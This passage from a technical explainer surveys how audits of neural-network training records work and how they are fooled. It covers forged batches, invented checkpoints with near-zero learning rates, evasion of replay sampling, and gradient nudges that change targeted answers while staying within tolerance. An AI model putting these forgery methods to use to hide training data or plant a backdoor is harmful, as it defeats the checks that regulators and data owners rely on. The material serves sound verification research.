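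Once honest reruns reproduce training exactly, the two sides can compare hashes (short fingerprints) of their checkpoints instead of measuring distances. If the final hashes differ, a binary search finds the first step where the runs differ, which takes about 17 comparisons for a run of 80,000 steps. A judge then needs to look at only a small part of the training.

A dishonest provider could exploit the rounding log. If it knew the auditor's GPU, it could choose which way to round each of n borderline values, and so choose among 2ⁿ possible models. All of them would come from the agreed data, and GPU noise changes a model much less than reordering the data does. Srivastava's group therefore doubt that a provider could plant a particular backdoor this way. An auditor could also suspect a log that required far more than 25 corrections per step. But the group leave the full effect of manipulated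 logs an open question.

*Verde* (2025) removes the need for a log by fixing the order of operations in software. Its library, RepOps, produces identical bits on different hardware, and added about 60% overhead when training a one-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100. The system is for customers who hire several trainers to run the same job, with a referee who settles disagreements by recomputing a small part. Running the job more than once at least doubles the computation, before counting the library's overhead.

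*Hawkeye* lets the provider keep its fast GPU routines and has the auditor imitate them on an ordinary processor. Badash and colleagues fed chosen numbers into three generations of NVIDIA GPU to work out how each one orders and rounds its sums, then wrote a simulator. It reproduced 4,096-by-4,096 matrix multiplications exactly, and the auditor needed to know only which GPU the provider had used. This partly answers the objection that the original hardware may be unavailable. The tests didn't include the V100's generation, and they covered matrix multiplication, not a complete training run. The provider would also have to keep its software from changing the order of operations between runs.

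### Language models trained across many machines

Large language models train on many GPUs at once. Each GPU computes part of the gradient, and combining the parts adds more sums whose order affects the result. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) found that a model's results change with the number of GPUs it is split across, and proposed a way to prevent this. Srivastava's group left distributed training to future work. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility of large models a "tractable engineering problem", based mostly on progress in running trained models.

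Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn achieved it for a complete pretraining run in *OPEN-1B* (2026). They trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 GPUs. They used RepOps for the arithmetic and fixed the order in which gradients are added within and between machines. The order of the training text depends only on a random seed and the list of source files, so it stays the same however many GPUs take part.

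An auditor can replay any step on one consumer device. The device does the work of each of the 48 GPUs in turn, adds the gradients in the same order as the cluster and applies the update. The hash of the result should match the published hash. Engineering problems split the original run into seven segments, and after each restart the researchers compared the hashes of repeated steps with the earlier ones.

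On all six machines, training ran 5.2 times slower than an optimised version in PyTorch, a standard software framework. Computing a hash at every step raised that to about 6.7 times. The group had already sped up training by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit integers. Partly because of the slowdown, they trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. OPEN-1B scored lower on average across the same benchmarks (25.4 against 31.9).

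Replaying a step exactly would expose almost any forging error of the size measured so far. Rounding the parameters to bfloat16 could still hide a tiny error, but the hash also covers running averages that the training algorithm keeps in 32-bit precision, where much smaller differences would show. Because the order of the text is fixed, a forger also couldn't pick a convenient batch from the existing data, and would have to insert a substitute document into the declared dataset at the right place.

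The auditor still has to replay the step that was faked. No document appears twice in OPEN-1B's training, so a forger could hide one by faking a single step out of 80,957. Replaying 1,000 random steps would have only about a 1.2% chance of including it. The owner of a missing document wouldn't know which step to check, since the forged record doesn't list the document. Replaying the whole run on one H100 at the cluster's per-GPU speed would take more than three and a half years, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to share the work. Anyone can confirm a reported mismatch, because honest replays all give the same bits.

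Most large models don't have such a record. Developers commonly train them in bfloat16, the format in which Suliman's group found the smallest gap between forgery and noise. They also commonly use update rules more complicated than the one behind the batch-size calculation. The largest network in the group's experiments had 5.7 million parameters, and the gap may be different for a model thousands of times larger. Suliman and colleagues also note that replaying every step may be impossible for large transformers trained on web-scale data.

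OPEN-1B's developers chose exact reproducibility before training began and published all their training data. The face-recognition company could give a regulator private access to its photographs, but it can't make a finished training run exactly reproducible. The regulator therefore has to rely on a measured tolerance for the existing model, but could demand exact replay for a future one. To hide a replaced batch, the company would then need a substitute whose update matches the original to the last bit.

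## Whether different data can produce exactly the same update

If the company found a substitute batch whose update was mathematically identical to the original's, the forging error would be zero, and even the strictest tolerance would not expose the substitution. Researchers call this exact forging. A strict verifier can catch most of the approximate substitutes described so far, so the value of a training record depends on whether exact substitutes exist and whether anyone can find them.

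Even substitute data that should give exactly the same update can leave a small error, because the computer rounds different intermediate numbers. Suliman and colleagues reason that this error is no larger than the ordinary reproduction error. A verifier who accepts honest records made on other hardware would therefore accept the forged one too. Only a bit-for-bit replay like OPEN-1B's might still detect the forgery.

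### Substitutes from the company's own data

Suppose the company can use only pictures from its own dataset of m examples. At a given checkpoint, each example i has a fixed gradient g_i, a list with one number for each of the network's n parameters. Two batches of the same size give the same update if their gradients have the same total. When one total is subtracted from the other, examples in both batches cancel, so an exact forgery requires a solution to

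$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, g_i = 0, \qquad z_i \in \{-1, 0, 1\}$$

in which at least one z_i is not zero. Here z_i is 1 for an example that appears only in the original batch, −1 for one that appears only in the forged batch, and 0 for the rest. The equation covers every pair of batches, so a verifier who shows that it has no such solution has ruled out forging any batch at that checkpoint.

Two different batches of data seem unlikely to produce exactly the same update by chance. MNIST's 60,000 training images can form about 2^7,300 different batches of 1,000, or 2^14,600 pairs of batches. If each of LeNet's 61,706 parameters contributed even one unpredictable bit to a gradient, the chance that any pair matched would be at most about 2^14,600 divided by 2^61,706. Baluta (2023), in *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, considered an argument of this kind but could not turn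 it into a proof. Real gradients resemble a lognormal distribution but failed a statistical test for it.

The thesis contains the full proof behind *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, which avoids probability altogether. It uses the difference between odd and even numbers. Suppose three examples have the gradients

$$g_1 = (1,\ 2,\ 3.75), \quad g_2 = (-2,\ 1.25,\ 2), \quad g_3 = (0.25,\ 2,\ 1)$$

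In units of a quarter, the gradients g₁, g₂ and g₃ are (4, 8, 15), (−8, 5, 8) and (1, 8, 4). Only g₁ has an odd last number, only g₂ has an odd middle number and only g₃ has an odd first number. Any combination that adds or subtracts g₁ therefore has an odd last number, which can't be zero. The same reasoning applies to g₂ and g₃, so no two different batches of these examples can have the same total gradient.

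For a real network, the verifier writes every gradient with a fixed number of binary digits and keeps only the last digit, which records whether the number is odd or even. Adding a number and subtracting it have the same effect on that digit, so the three possible values of z_i reduce to two, which record whether the example is involved. The verifier then uses Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, to look for a set of examples whose last digits cancel in every position. If no such set exists, the checkpoint cannot be forged from that pool of data. The method requires more parameters than examples. Searching directly for whole-number solutions to the original equation appears to be as hard as integer programming, an NP-hard problem, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

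A failed check leaves open whether forging is possible. In a one-parameter model, gradients of 1 and 3 fail the check because both are odd and their last binary digits cancel, but neither their sum nor their difference is zero. The check also fails if the pool contains two identical pictures with the same label, and then forging is possible because either copy can replace the other.

Baluta's group tested 25 checkpoints of LeNet5 on MNIST, 25 of a small ResNet with about 1.5 million parameters on CIFAR-10, and five of a VGG network with 5.7 million parameters, also on CIFAR-10. With 26 binary digits after the point, the check proved all 55 checkpoints unforgeable. For networks with millions of parameters, the check took about 21 minutes per checkpoint on average. The main tests used 400 candidate batches of 64 examples, which can contain at most 25,600 different examples. The earlier forging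 experiments used the same number of batches.

The company has to replace the woman's picture in every batch that used it, so a verifier can reject a forged record that keeps the original checkpoints if the step for even one of those batches is unforgeable. In a talk also titled *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta presented the check as a way for courts to resolve copyright claims against AI companies. A court would still need the genuine checkpoints, because the proof does not rule out a record with different checkpoints that ends at the same model.

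The proof also does not quite match ordinary training. It compares totals of gradients in fixed-point arithmetic, whereas most training uses floating-point numbers, multiplies the total by η/b and rounds again. With η = 0.01 and b = 64, the smallest difference that 26 binary digits can represent shrinks to about 2 × 10⁻¹², which is usually lost when the computer stores a parameter in 32 bits. Two different totals could therefore leave the same stored parameters, but only if the difference were that small for every parameter, and the published attacks produce much larger differences.

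The more important limit is that the proof covers only replacements from the dataset that the verifier checked. A dishonest company could take pictures from elsewhere or make new ones.

### One made-up example is not enough

Suliman and colleagues prove that exact forging is impossible for a batch of one in fully connected networks, where every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before it. This holds even if the forger can make up an example using any real numbers as pixel values.

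The proof works because the gradient determines the picture. During training, each unit in the first layer receives an error signal δ, which measures how fast the loss rises as that unit's input rises. The gradient for the unit's bias, a constant that the unit adds to its input, is δ. The gradient for the weight that connects pixel x_j to the unit is x_jδ. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the pixel, so if the weight gradient is 1 and the bias gradient is 2, the pixel must have been 0.5. Repeating the division for each weight recovers every pixel, and a similar argument at the last layer recovers the label, provided it names a single class.

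The division needs at least one signal that isn't zero. ReLU units output zero when their input is negative, so in a network that uses them, a picture could make every unit in the first layer output zero. Any other picture with the same label that did this would produce exactly the same gradient. This should be rare in a network with many units.

Biases matter too, as Dixit and colleagues show for linear regression. If a model predicts wx for an input x and the correct answer is y, the gradient is (wx − y)x. With w = 1, the example x = 2, y = 1 has a gradient of 1 × 2 = 2, and the example x = 1, y = −1 has a gradient of 2 × 1 = 2, so either can replace the other. If the model also has a bias, the prediction errors must match as well, and the forgery fails because the errors here are 1 and 2. Dixit and colleagues show that with a bias, only the original example gives exactly the same gradient,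 unless that gradient is zero.

### Larger batches leave room

In a larger batch, the forger can change several images so that the effects cancel. Suliman's group keep all the labels and add a table of changes P to the images, with one column per image. If W₁ contains the weights of the first layer and D₁ the error signals, with one row per image, the changes must satisfy

$$W_1^{\top} P = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P D_1 = 0$$

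The first equation ensures that each change to the data leaves the first layer's output the same, so every later layer receives the same values and the error signals don't change. The second makes the changes to the first layer's gradient cancel out across the batch. Together they leave the whole update unchanged.

With d pixels per image, b images and d₁ units in the first hidden layer, P has db unknown entries. The two equations impose d₁b + d₁d conditions on them. There are infinitely many solutions whenever

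$$db > d_1(d + b)$$

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a batch of 32 has 25,088 unknowns. A network with 8 hidden units imposes 8 × 816 = 6,528 conditions, far fewer than the number of unknowns. With 100 hidden units there are 81,600 conditions, so the theorem gives no guarantee. If the 32 images' error signals are also linearly independent, P = 0 is the only solution and this method fails.

A larger batch restores the guarantee. Rearranging the inequality for a first layer with fewer units than the image has pixels gives

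$$b > \frac{d\,d_1}{d - d_1}$$

For 100 hidden units, the inequality requires a batch of at least 115, which is an ordinary size. For 784 or more, no batch is large enough.

The group used the method on 32 MNIST digits and a network with 8 hidden units. The forged batch had an error of about 10⁻⁷, within the range of hardware noise they had measured.

For a model with a single layer and no biases, the forger can change the labels as well. The gradient G is then

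$$G = \frac{1}{b} X D$$

where X contains the images and D the prediction errors. The forger picks a new table of errors D′, solves X′D′ = bG for new images X′, and chooses labels that make those errors correct. The only conditions are that each example's errors sum to zero and that the new table can reproduce G.

Infinitely many different batches produce exactly the same update if the batch size b is greater than the rank of G, the number of independent columns in it. With ten classes, the rank can't exceed nine because each example's errors sum to zero, so any batch of ten or more examples is large enough. The examples Suliman's group made for MNIST and CIFAR-10 had forging errors of around 10⁻⁷, five orders of magnitude smaller than in earlier attacks.

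### Why these solutions are not yet forgeries

The equations allow pixels to be any real numbers, but an image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. A solution might require a pixel of −12 or 83.4, and a verifier would immediately reject either. A genuine label also assigns each digit to one class, but the one-layer method can produce invalid labels, such as 0.7 of a "3" and −0.2 of a "5".

Having infinitely many real solutions doesn't help much with this. Suppose a forger may change two pixels by p₁ and p₂ as long as

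$$p_2 = 1.4142\,p_1$$

There are infinitely many real solutions, but the smallest one in positive whole numbers is p₁ = 5,000 and p₂ = 7,071, and both are far above 255, the most a pixel can change. A real batch has thousands of such conditions. Rounding each pixel to the nearest valid value would bring back a forging error, and Suliman's group did not measure its size. A small enough error could still pass a loose tolerance.

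The group also searched exhaustively, using images with four pixels and only two to six brightness levels because even two-pixel images with three classes form about 19 billion possible batches of two. In each of 14 settings, they compared one batch with every other possible batch and found none with the same gradient. For the one-layer model, four of those settings had batches of three or more, which is large enough for infinitely many real-valued solutions.

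These searches reveal little about full-sized images, because the largest covered fewer than eight million batches. A thousand MNIST images contain more than six million bits of pixel data, so there are about 2^6,260,000 possible batches of that size. LeNet's 32-bit parameters can take at most 2^1,974,592 different values. Batches far outnumber the possible results of a training step, so almost every batch must share its stored result with another batch of valid images.

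The count doesn't give the company a way to find a match for its own batch. Almost all possible images look like random static, so a batch of real photographs could be among the few batches that have no match. Similarly, a cryptographic hash function must give some different files the same fingerprint, but it is useful as long as nobody can find such files. The count also doesn't contradict Baluta's proof, since a fixed pool of 60,000 images has only about 2^7,300 batches of 1,000.

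Whether exact forging is a practical threat therefore depends on how hard it is to find valid solutions. Suliman and colleagues say no efficient method is known, and they conjecture that the task may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression. They have no proof, although elsewhere in the paper they call the task infeasible without qualification. Integer programming is hard in the worst case, but particular problems can be much easier, and a forger can use any solution that works.

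The barrier also applies only to data with few permitted values. A forger could alter a table of laboratory measurements recorded to many decimal places more freely than a photograph. The solutions for P can be scaled down, so the forger could make the changes small enough to keep every measurement plausible.

### How rare are close matches?

For close matches, Dixit and colleagues prove that the forging set, the region of examples that imitate a given gradient to within ε, has a volume of at most

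$$C\,\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

where d is the number of values in an example and C does not depend on ε. To define r, they use a matrix that records how fast each parameter's gradient changes when each input value changes. Its singular values measure how strongly the gradient responds to a change of the example in each of d perpendicular directions. The number r is an upper limit on how many of these responses can be weaker than a threshold γ.

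The exponent comes from counting small regions. Around any point in the forging set, a forger can move a distance proportional to ε in each of the d − r sensitive directions, and a distance proportional to √ε in the others. That gives a local volume proportional to

$$\varepsilon^{d-r}\cdot\varepsilon^{r/2} = \varepsilon^{d-r/2}$$

Covering the whole space with balls of radius √ε takes a number of balls proportional to ε^(−d/2), and multiplying the two gives ε^((d−r)/2).

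The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth, that the matrix changes at a limited rate L, and that r is smaller than d everywhere in a bounded region of possible examples. An extension covers losses that are smooth almost everywhere. Dixit's group explain that without the condition on r, the gradient could be constant around an example, and any nearby point would be a perfect substitute. Examples that the model already handles well come close to this case, because their gradients are almost zero and barely change with the input. The theorem covers a region containing such examples only if γ is very small, which makes C very large. The bound is therefore weakest for these examples, which Suliman's group found were the easiest to forge.

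The number of pixels causes another difficulty. For fixed ε, the bound can grow without limit as d increases. Even in the best case, r = 0, the bound for a 784-pixel image is smaller than the entire space only if

$$\varepsilon < 0.000075\,\frac{\gamma^2}{L}$$

Below that level, halving ε divides it by 2³⁹². But averaging over a batch lets a replacement example's gradient differ more from the original's, so Dixit's bound for a single replacement grows with the batch size.

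They also use the volume to bound the chance of drawing a suitable substitute at random. If the data come from a smooth distribution in which extreme values are rare, that chance is at most another constant times ε^((d−r)/2), plus a term for data outside the bounded region. The second term does not shrink with ε. Digital photographs don't have a smooth distribution in this sense, because their pixels take a limited set of values and the same file can appear many times.

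### Would a forged batch look strange?

These bounds don't support the inference by Dixit and colleagues that a forger must rely on "highly atypical data points", which a statistical test could pick out. The bounds limit how often a random draw gives a match, but a forger searches for one, and a rare match can be an ordinary picture. If one photograph in a million had a close enough gradient, a company with ten million photographs could expect about ten matches. An auditor who examined those ten photographs would see nothing unusual in them. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that, for linear regression, a forger can construct a match by solving the equations, and that the low probability applies to sampling without deliberate selection.

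Their inference is more plausible when the match must be so close that no existing photograph qualifies. The company would then have to make a picture, and one that solves the equations might well look like static. But the forging set also includes slightly altered copies of the original. Changing one pixel of the woman's picture by a single brightness level would barely affect the gradient, and the result would look like any other face photograph in a statistical test.

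The record would then still contain a recognisable picture of the woman. A verifier who has the deleted picture can search the listed data for near copies, which an exact file comparison would miss. The company could avoid this by using a picture of somebody else, but it would need one with almost the same gradient. It would also have to explain where a made-up picture came from, because a photograph in a genuine training set has a source the verifier can ask to see.

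## Inventing a training record for a finished model

A forger who has only a model's finished parameters has no genuine record to edit and must invent the whole path that led to them. Suppose a start-up steals the face-recognition company's model and tells a regulator that it trained the model itself, from random parameters, on photographs it had licensed. It needs a record that begins with plausible random values, ends at the stolen parameters and passes the replay check in between. A provider that did train its own model can also need an invented record if the real one would reveal something it wants to hide, such as that training started from somebody else's model.

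### How proof-of-learning works

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) tried to make faking such records take a lot of computation. During training, the owner saves the parameters every k steps. For every step, the owner also records which examples were in the batch, a cryptographic signature of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The owner then encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, which stops a thief from copying it or claiming to have published first. The owner can keep the data private until the verifier asks for particular batches, and the signatures prevent the owner from making up new data to fit the record at that point.

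The verifier first checks the starting parameters. If the owner built on an existing model, that model needs its own proof. Otherwise, the starting values should look like random draws from a standard distribution. The verifier tests each layer for this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares a set of values with a distribution. Without this test, a thief could present the stolen model as a random starting point and add a few genuine training steps. On average, a ResNet-50 failed the test after one training step and a ResNet-20 after seven, when both still classified images barely better than chance.

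For each epoch, the verifier then measures the distance between neighbouring checkpoints, ranks the distances and replays the Q largest. Honest updates tend to be small, while a fake record often contains a big jump somewhere. If an epoch has S steps, the verifier repeats a share of the training equal to

$$\frac{Qk}{S}$$

The main experiments used 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps. With k = 100 and Q = 1, the verifier would repeat about a quarter of them. Jia and colleagues point out that developers usually save a checkpoint every epoch anyway, so k = 390 needs no extra storage, but the verifier would then have to repeat the entire run even with Q = 1.

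To set the tolerance ε, Jia's group divide every error by the distance between two models trained independently on the same data. On this scale, ε has to be larger than any honest reproduction error and well below 1. When they replayed the training of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the largest error was about 0.001 if they replayed one step at a time, but 0.955 if they replayed the whole run from the same starting values and batches. The full replay therefore ended almost as far from the original model as an independently trained one would. A larger k saves storage but forces the verifier to accept a larger ε.

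### Why faking a record looked expensive

Jia and colleagues define a dishonest spoof as a fake record that passes the check and takes less computation than training. They consider four kinds:

- Retraining-based spoofing recreates the owner's exact record.
- Stochastic spoofing produces a different but valid record for the same model.
- Structurally correct spoofing produces a record that contains invalid steps but passes anyway.
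- Distillation-based spoofing produces a valid record for a slightly modified model that performs as well as the original.

They dismiss the first because hardware noise enters at every step, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the length of training. For the second, a forger might try to run training backwards. Given the parameters w_t, the forger looks for earlier parameters that satisfy

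$$w_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(w_{t-1}) = w_t$$

The unknown appears inside the gradient, so the forger has to guess a solution and test it, and each test takes as much computation as an honest training step. When Jia's group tried this for 50 steps, the parameters they reached also failed the test for random starting values. They conjecture, without proof, that inverting a training run with such methods always takes at least as much computation as training. The conjecture does not cover other methods.

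The simplest invalid record splices two genuine ones. The thief trains a new model for a short time, jumps to the stolen parameters and fine-tunes those for one epoch. Every step except the jump would replay correctly. A verifier who replayed 200 of the 78,000 steps at random would have only a 1 in 390 chance of finding the jump. Checking the largest steps first would find it immediately, because the jump is about as long as the distance between unrelated models.

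Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a forger who knows Q can get around the ranking by taking Q genuine steps per epoch with a huge learning rate, so that the verifier checks only those. As defenses, they suggest raising Q, checking some steps at random, or testing the accuracy of intermediate models, which the large steps would probably reduce.

### Invented checkpoints that are too close together to fail

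Later in 2021, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* by Zhang, Liu and colleagues described a fake that takes less computation. The attacker invents a series of checkpoints between a random-looking start and the stolen parameters, each closer to the next than the tolerance. Training on the listed data then has to leave the parameters almost unchanged.

Suppose a forger steals a model with one parameter, whose value is 0.6. The forged record starts at 0.1 and reaches 0.6 in 100 equal steps of 0.005, and the verifier tolerates a mismatch of up to 0.01 per step. If every batch has a gradient of zero, the verifier's replay of the first step stays at 0.1, while the recorded value is 0.105. This mismatch of 0.005 is within the tolerance, so the step passes, as does every later one. The verifier therefore accepts a path to 0.6 using data that would never have moved the parameter.

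To get such data, Zhang's group made small changes to ordinary pictures until the model had almost nothing left to learn from them. On CIFAR-10, the average loss fell from 0.43 to 0.04, and the squared length of the gradient fell from 61 to 0.12. The altered pictures looked the same to the eye. To create the initial parameters, the group drew values from the permitted distribution and arranged them in the same order of size as the stolen parameters. This brought the initial parameters closer to the stolen model, and they still passed the test for randomness because it checks only which values occur, not where they are.

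Each step of the fake record takes one gradient computation for the update and about 30 for adjusting the pictures. A fake with T′ steps therefore costs less than 78,000 honest steps if

$$31\,T' < 78{,}000$$

or T′ is below about 2,516. A fake with 1,000 steps would take about 40% of the honest computation. In measured running time on CIFAR-10, the fake both passed and took less time than training when it had between 1,000 and 4,000 steps. On CIFAR-100 the range was only 1,300 to 1,700. The attack also worked on ten classes of ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 when the forger's pictures came from a different half of the dataset.

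A faster version adjusts 100 batches together. It raised the upper limit on CIFAR-10 from 4,000 steps to 6,000, although by the paper's formula it should need a hundredth of the computation. The formula counts a gradient over 100 batches as a single computation, and the batches didn't fit in the computer's memory.

Zhang and colleagues also tried training honestly for a while and then altering one batch so that it would move the model directly to the stolen parameters. This attack failed. After it had run for about as long as honest training takes, the error on CIFAR-10 was 0.28, compared with 0.03 for a genuine record.

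### Vanishingly small updates

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who included most of the scheme's designers, agreed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that the scheme was insecure, but thought this attack was easy to stop. The attack had used k = 100 and, on CIFAR-100, a tolerance of 0.1, which accepts an error of up to one tenth of the distance between unrelated models. The verifier chooses both settings, and when Fang's group divided them by ten, the attack could no longer adjust the CIFAR-100 pictures well enough. Training software adds small constants to some calculations for stability, and these keep the gradient from reaching zero even on a perfectly classified picture.

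Their own attack doesn't need special pictures. A record that lists a learning rate close to zero will produce tiny updates with any data, even random noise. Each invented checkpoint costs roughly as much as running the model once on an input. By their count, the earlier attack costs at least

$$(43n + 1)\,k$$

such runs per checkpoint, where n is the number of rounds of adjustment. With n = 10 and k = 100, that is 43,100. The cheap fake passed on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a tolerance of 0.008, even though the verifier replayed every step. A smaller tolerance only makes the forger place the checkpoints closer together, and eventually it rejects honest records. A verifier who read the settings might well object that steps this small could never have covered the distance, but the original procedure had no such check.

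Fang and colleagues also carried out the evasion that the designers acknowledged in 2021. With Q = 5, the verifier always replayed the forger's five genuine steps in each epoch and none of the invented ones.

Their remedy for the tiny updates is a tolerance that depends on the size of the step. If g is the update in the record and g′ is the verifier's recomputed update, the step passes only if

$$\lVert g - g' \rVert < \alpha\,\min\big(\lVert g\rVert,\ \lVert g'\rVert\big)$$

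With α = 1, the difference between the two updates must be shorter than either of them. The two updates and their difference form a triangle, and the angle opposite a triangle's shortest side is at most 60 degrees, so the updates must point within 60 degrees of each other. In the one-parameter example, g is 0.005 and g′ is zero, so their difference is no shorter than g and the step fails. Every attack the group tried, both its own and earlier ones, failed under this rule.

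They do not claim it is secure. A provably sound scheme would need the right tolerance for the noise at each step, which varies with the machine and the software. Unless the verifier replays every step, it would also need a way to choose steps whose validity guarantees that the others are valid. Someone would also have to show that knowing the finished parameters doesn't reduce the computation needed to find a genuine path to them, which Fang's group regard as an open problem in learning theory.

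Their experiments favour the verifier on that last point. Two independently trained ResNet-20 models ended up about 71 units apart, although each model's parameter vector was only about 55 units long, so a thief can't expect to reach the stolen model by retraining. At the two stages of training they report in most detail, no single training image produced an update that moved the thief's model closer to the stolen one. Since a batch averages the updates from its images, reordering the data wouldn't have helped either. Making up new data also failed in their tests. The successful fakes all contained invalid steps, and none of these studies found a way to produce a fully valid record with little computation.

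The group therefore recommends more use of commitments. A forger who must commit to all the data before the verifier chooses which steps to replay can't wait and make up data only for those steps.

### Looking for traces of the claimed data

Proof-of-learning is meant to stop forgers who want to save computation. A company that trained on pirated books might be willing to spend more than the cost of training to hide it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore aims for a check that works against any forger with feasible resources. Its verifier receives the data, the code and the checkpoints, and looks for signs that each checkpoint had just been trained on the data listed before it.

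For an example d and a checkpoint W, they measure memorisation as

$$M(d, W) = \big(\text{average loss on held-out data}\big) - \mathcal{L}(d, W)$$

A model's advantage on text it trained on fades as training continues. In an honest record, memorisation of each segment of data is therefore highest, on average, at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 and in the Pythia language models, where it was clearer in larger models. An invented checkpoint lacks this pattern because the model never trained on the listed text.

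The same idea gives a rough upper limit on how much data a provider skipped. The verifier calculates how much the memorisation of each example rose during the segment and finds the level that separates the lowest 10% of held-out examples from the rest. Data the provider skipped should behave like held-out data, so about 10% of it should fall below that level. If 4% of the listed examples fall below it, the provider skipped at most about 4/10, or 40%, of the segment's data. The true share may be much lower, because memorisation of some examples rises little even when the model trains on them.

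Choi's group tested four forgeries on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters:

| Forgery | What gave it away |
|---|---|
| Joining two training runs | A large jump in the parameters, and no memory of the text listed before the join |
| Inventing checkpoints on a straight line between real ones | No memorisation of the listed text |
| Leaving out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment | A higher estimate of the skipped share |
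| Adding 50% more text of the same kind, or 5% of computer code | An unusually large change in the parameters, confirmed by replaying the segment |

Memorisation tests don't detect added data, because the verifier doesn't know what text to look for. Replaying a few random segments will probably catch a provider that added text to most segments, but would miss a modest amount added to a few. Choi and colleagues say this is why their method can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. A provider might also hide additions by leaving out a similar amount of listed data, or by temporarily using a lower learning rate than the record states. The group didn't test whether a provider could do this without harming the model.

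They also didn't run the attacks that use altered data or convenient starting values. Their defence against those attacks is to calculate the starting values and the order of the data from a hash of the entire dataset, so changing one character anywhere completely changes both. A forger who wants to alter a batch to suit a particular checkpoint must finalise the data before knowing which checkpoint the batch will be applied to. This is a good argument against the known methods, but the group acknowledge that the defence wouldn't stop a forger who learned to make data that produces a chosen update at almost any checkpoint.

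Running the new tests on 1% of the data adds about 1.3% to the compute needed for training, not counting any replay. The evidence comes from language models trained on their text once or twice. A face-recognition model is trained on the same photographs for many epochs, and Choi's group says the tests may need changes for image models trained this way.

### Comparing gradients at the end of an interval

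*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) returns to replay but measures the mismatch differently. The system is for a customer who pays a provider to fine-tune a model. The customer publishes the starting model, the data, the order of the data and the learning rate in advance. The provider trains the model, saves a checkpoint at the end of every interval of s steps, and commits to all the checkpoints. After that, a random draw decides which intervals a committee will check.

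The committee replays an interval to get its own final parameters. It then computes gradients on the same batch at those parameters and at the recorded checkpoint, and compares the two gradients number by number. The limits on the difference come from honest replays on ten kinds of GPU and are tripled for safety. Each of a range of percentiles has its own limit, because a single overall distance can hide a large change to a few parameters. Su's group compared gradients rather than parameters because operations such as scaling can make a deviation look small in the parameters.

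They tested four kinds of cheating on the language models Qwen3-4B and BERT-large, the image classifier ResNet-152 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. The provider dropped one tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient, computed in lower precision than promised or altered the input data. Each trial had 1,000 intervals, 200 of them false. The check rejected all the false intervals and accepted all the honest ones. On average, the mismatches exceeded the limits by factors of about 700 to more than two million.

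In a fifth attack, the provider knew OVIG's limits and added as much of a harmful gradient as they allowed, to change particular answers. Without a check, the attack changed 86% of the targeted answers on Qwen3-4B and all of them on ResNet-152 and BERT-large. Under those limits, it changed none. The group didn't run this attack on Stable Diffusion.

They also tested the same attack against simplified versions of older checks. The attack on Qwen3-4B never passed a limit on the distance between parameters, as in proof-of-learning, with one-step intervals, but always passed it with 2,000-step intervals. It passed a limit based on the memorisation test 86% of the time. OVIG's limits stopped it at every interval length up to 2,000 steps.

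None of the five attacks used an invented record, and none replaced a batch with another chosen to produce a similar update. Because the customer fixes the data and learning rate, a provider can't write a learning rate near zero into the record, which should block the fake that takes the least work. But a company that trains a model for itself also chooses those settings, and could choose them to suit a model it already had. Su and colleagues claim to detect only deviations that change the gradients by more than the limits.

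### How many intervals to check

The result of no missed intervals applies to intervals that somebody checks. In the trials of ordinary cheating, Su's group checked all 1,000, but in the deployments they describe, the committee would open between 1% and 15%. If F of N intervals are false and the verifier checks q at random, the chance of missing every false one is

$$\binom{N-F}{q} \bigg/ \binom{N}{q}$$

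If 200 of 1,000 intervals are false, a verifier who checks 20 at random will miss all of them about 1% of the time. If only one is false, the verifier will miss it 98% of the time and would have to check 950 intervals for a 95% chance of finding it. With ten false intervals, about 260 checks would give the same chance of finding at least one.

These figures assume that the test never passes a false interval. If it detected only one in ten of the false intervals it checked, the 20 checks would find none of the 200 about 67% of the time.

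Random checks work well against a wholly invented record because nearly every interval is false. The tiny-step fakes by Zhang's and Fang's groups passed because the test on each interval was too weak, so replaying more intervals wouldn't have helped. The other fake by Fang's group passed because the forger knew which steps the verifier would choose, so replaying more steps would have exposed it. Replaying the join in a spliced record would expose the forgery, but the verifier has to find the join among thousands of honest steps. It makes sense for the verifier to check the largest steps for joins and a random selection of steps for other forgeries, choosing the random steps after the provider has committed to the record.

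The verifier is also more likely to catch an omission if the missing data appeared often in training. Suppose the face-recognition company trained for 200 epochs and saved five checkpoints in each, giving 1,000 intervals. The woman's picture was in 200 of them, so a record that leaves it out has 200 false intervals, and 20 checks would almost certainly include one. If a language model was trained on a pirated book only once, within a single interval, 20 checks among 1,000 intervals would have a 2% chance of including it.

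### Making a false record unprofitable

If a verifier can't check enough intervals to catch every forger, a large enough penalty might still discourage them. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, design a system for a blockchain that pays people to train models. They give up on catching every forgery and try to ensure that cheating never pays. Suppose honest training costs M and earns a reward R, and a trainer who fails the check pays a penalty of γR. If there is no competition for the reward, a trainer who does only a share ρ of the work honestly can expect to earn

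$$u(\rho) = \big[\,Q(\rho) - \gamma\,(1 - Q(\rho))\,\big]R - \rho M$$

where Q(ρ) is now the probability of passing the check. Take a reward of twice the training cost, no penalty, and a verifier who replays 10 of 1,000 stages. Skipping one stage saves 0.1% of M. It also brings a 1% chance of losing the reward, an expected loss of 2% of M, so the trainer loses twenty times what they save.

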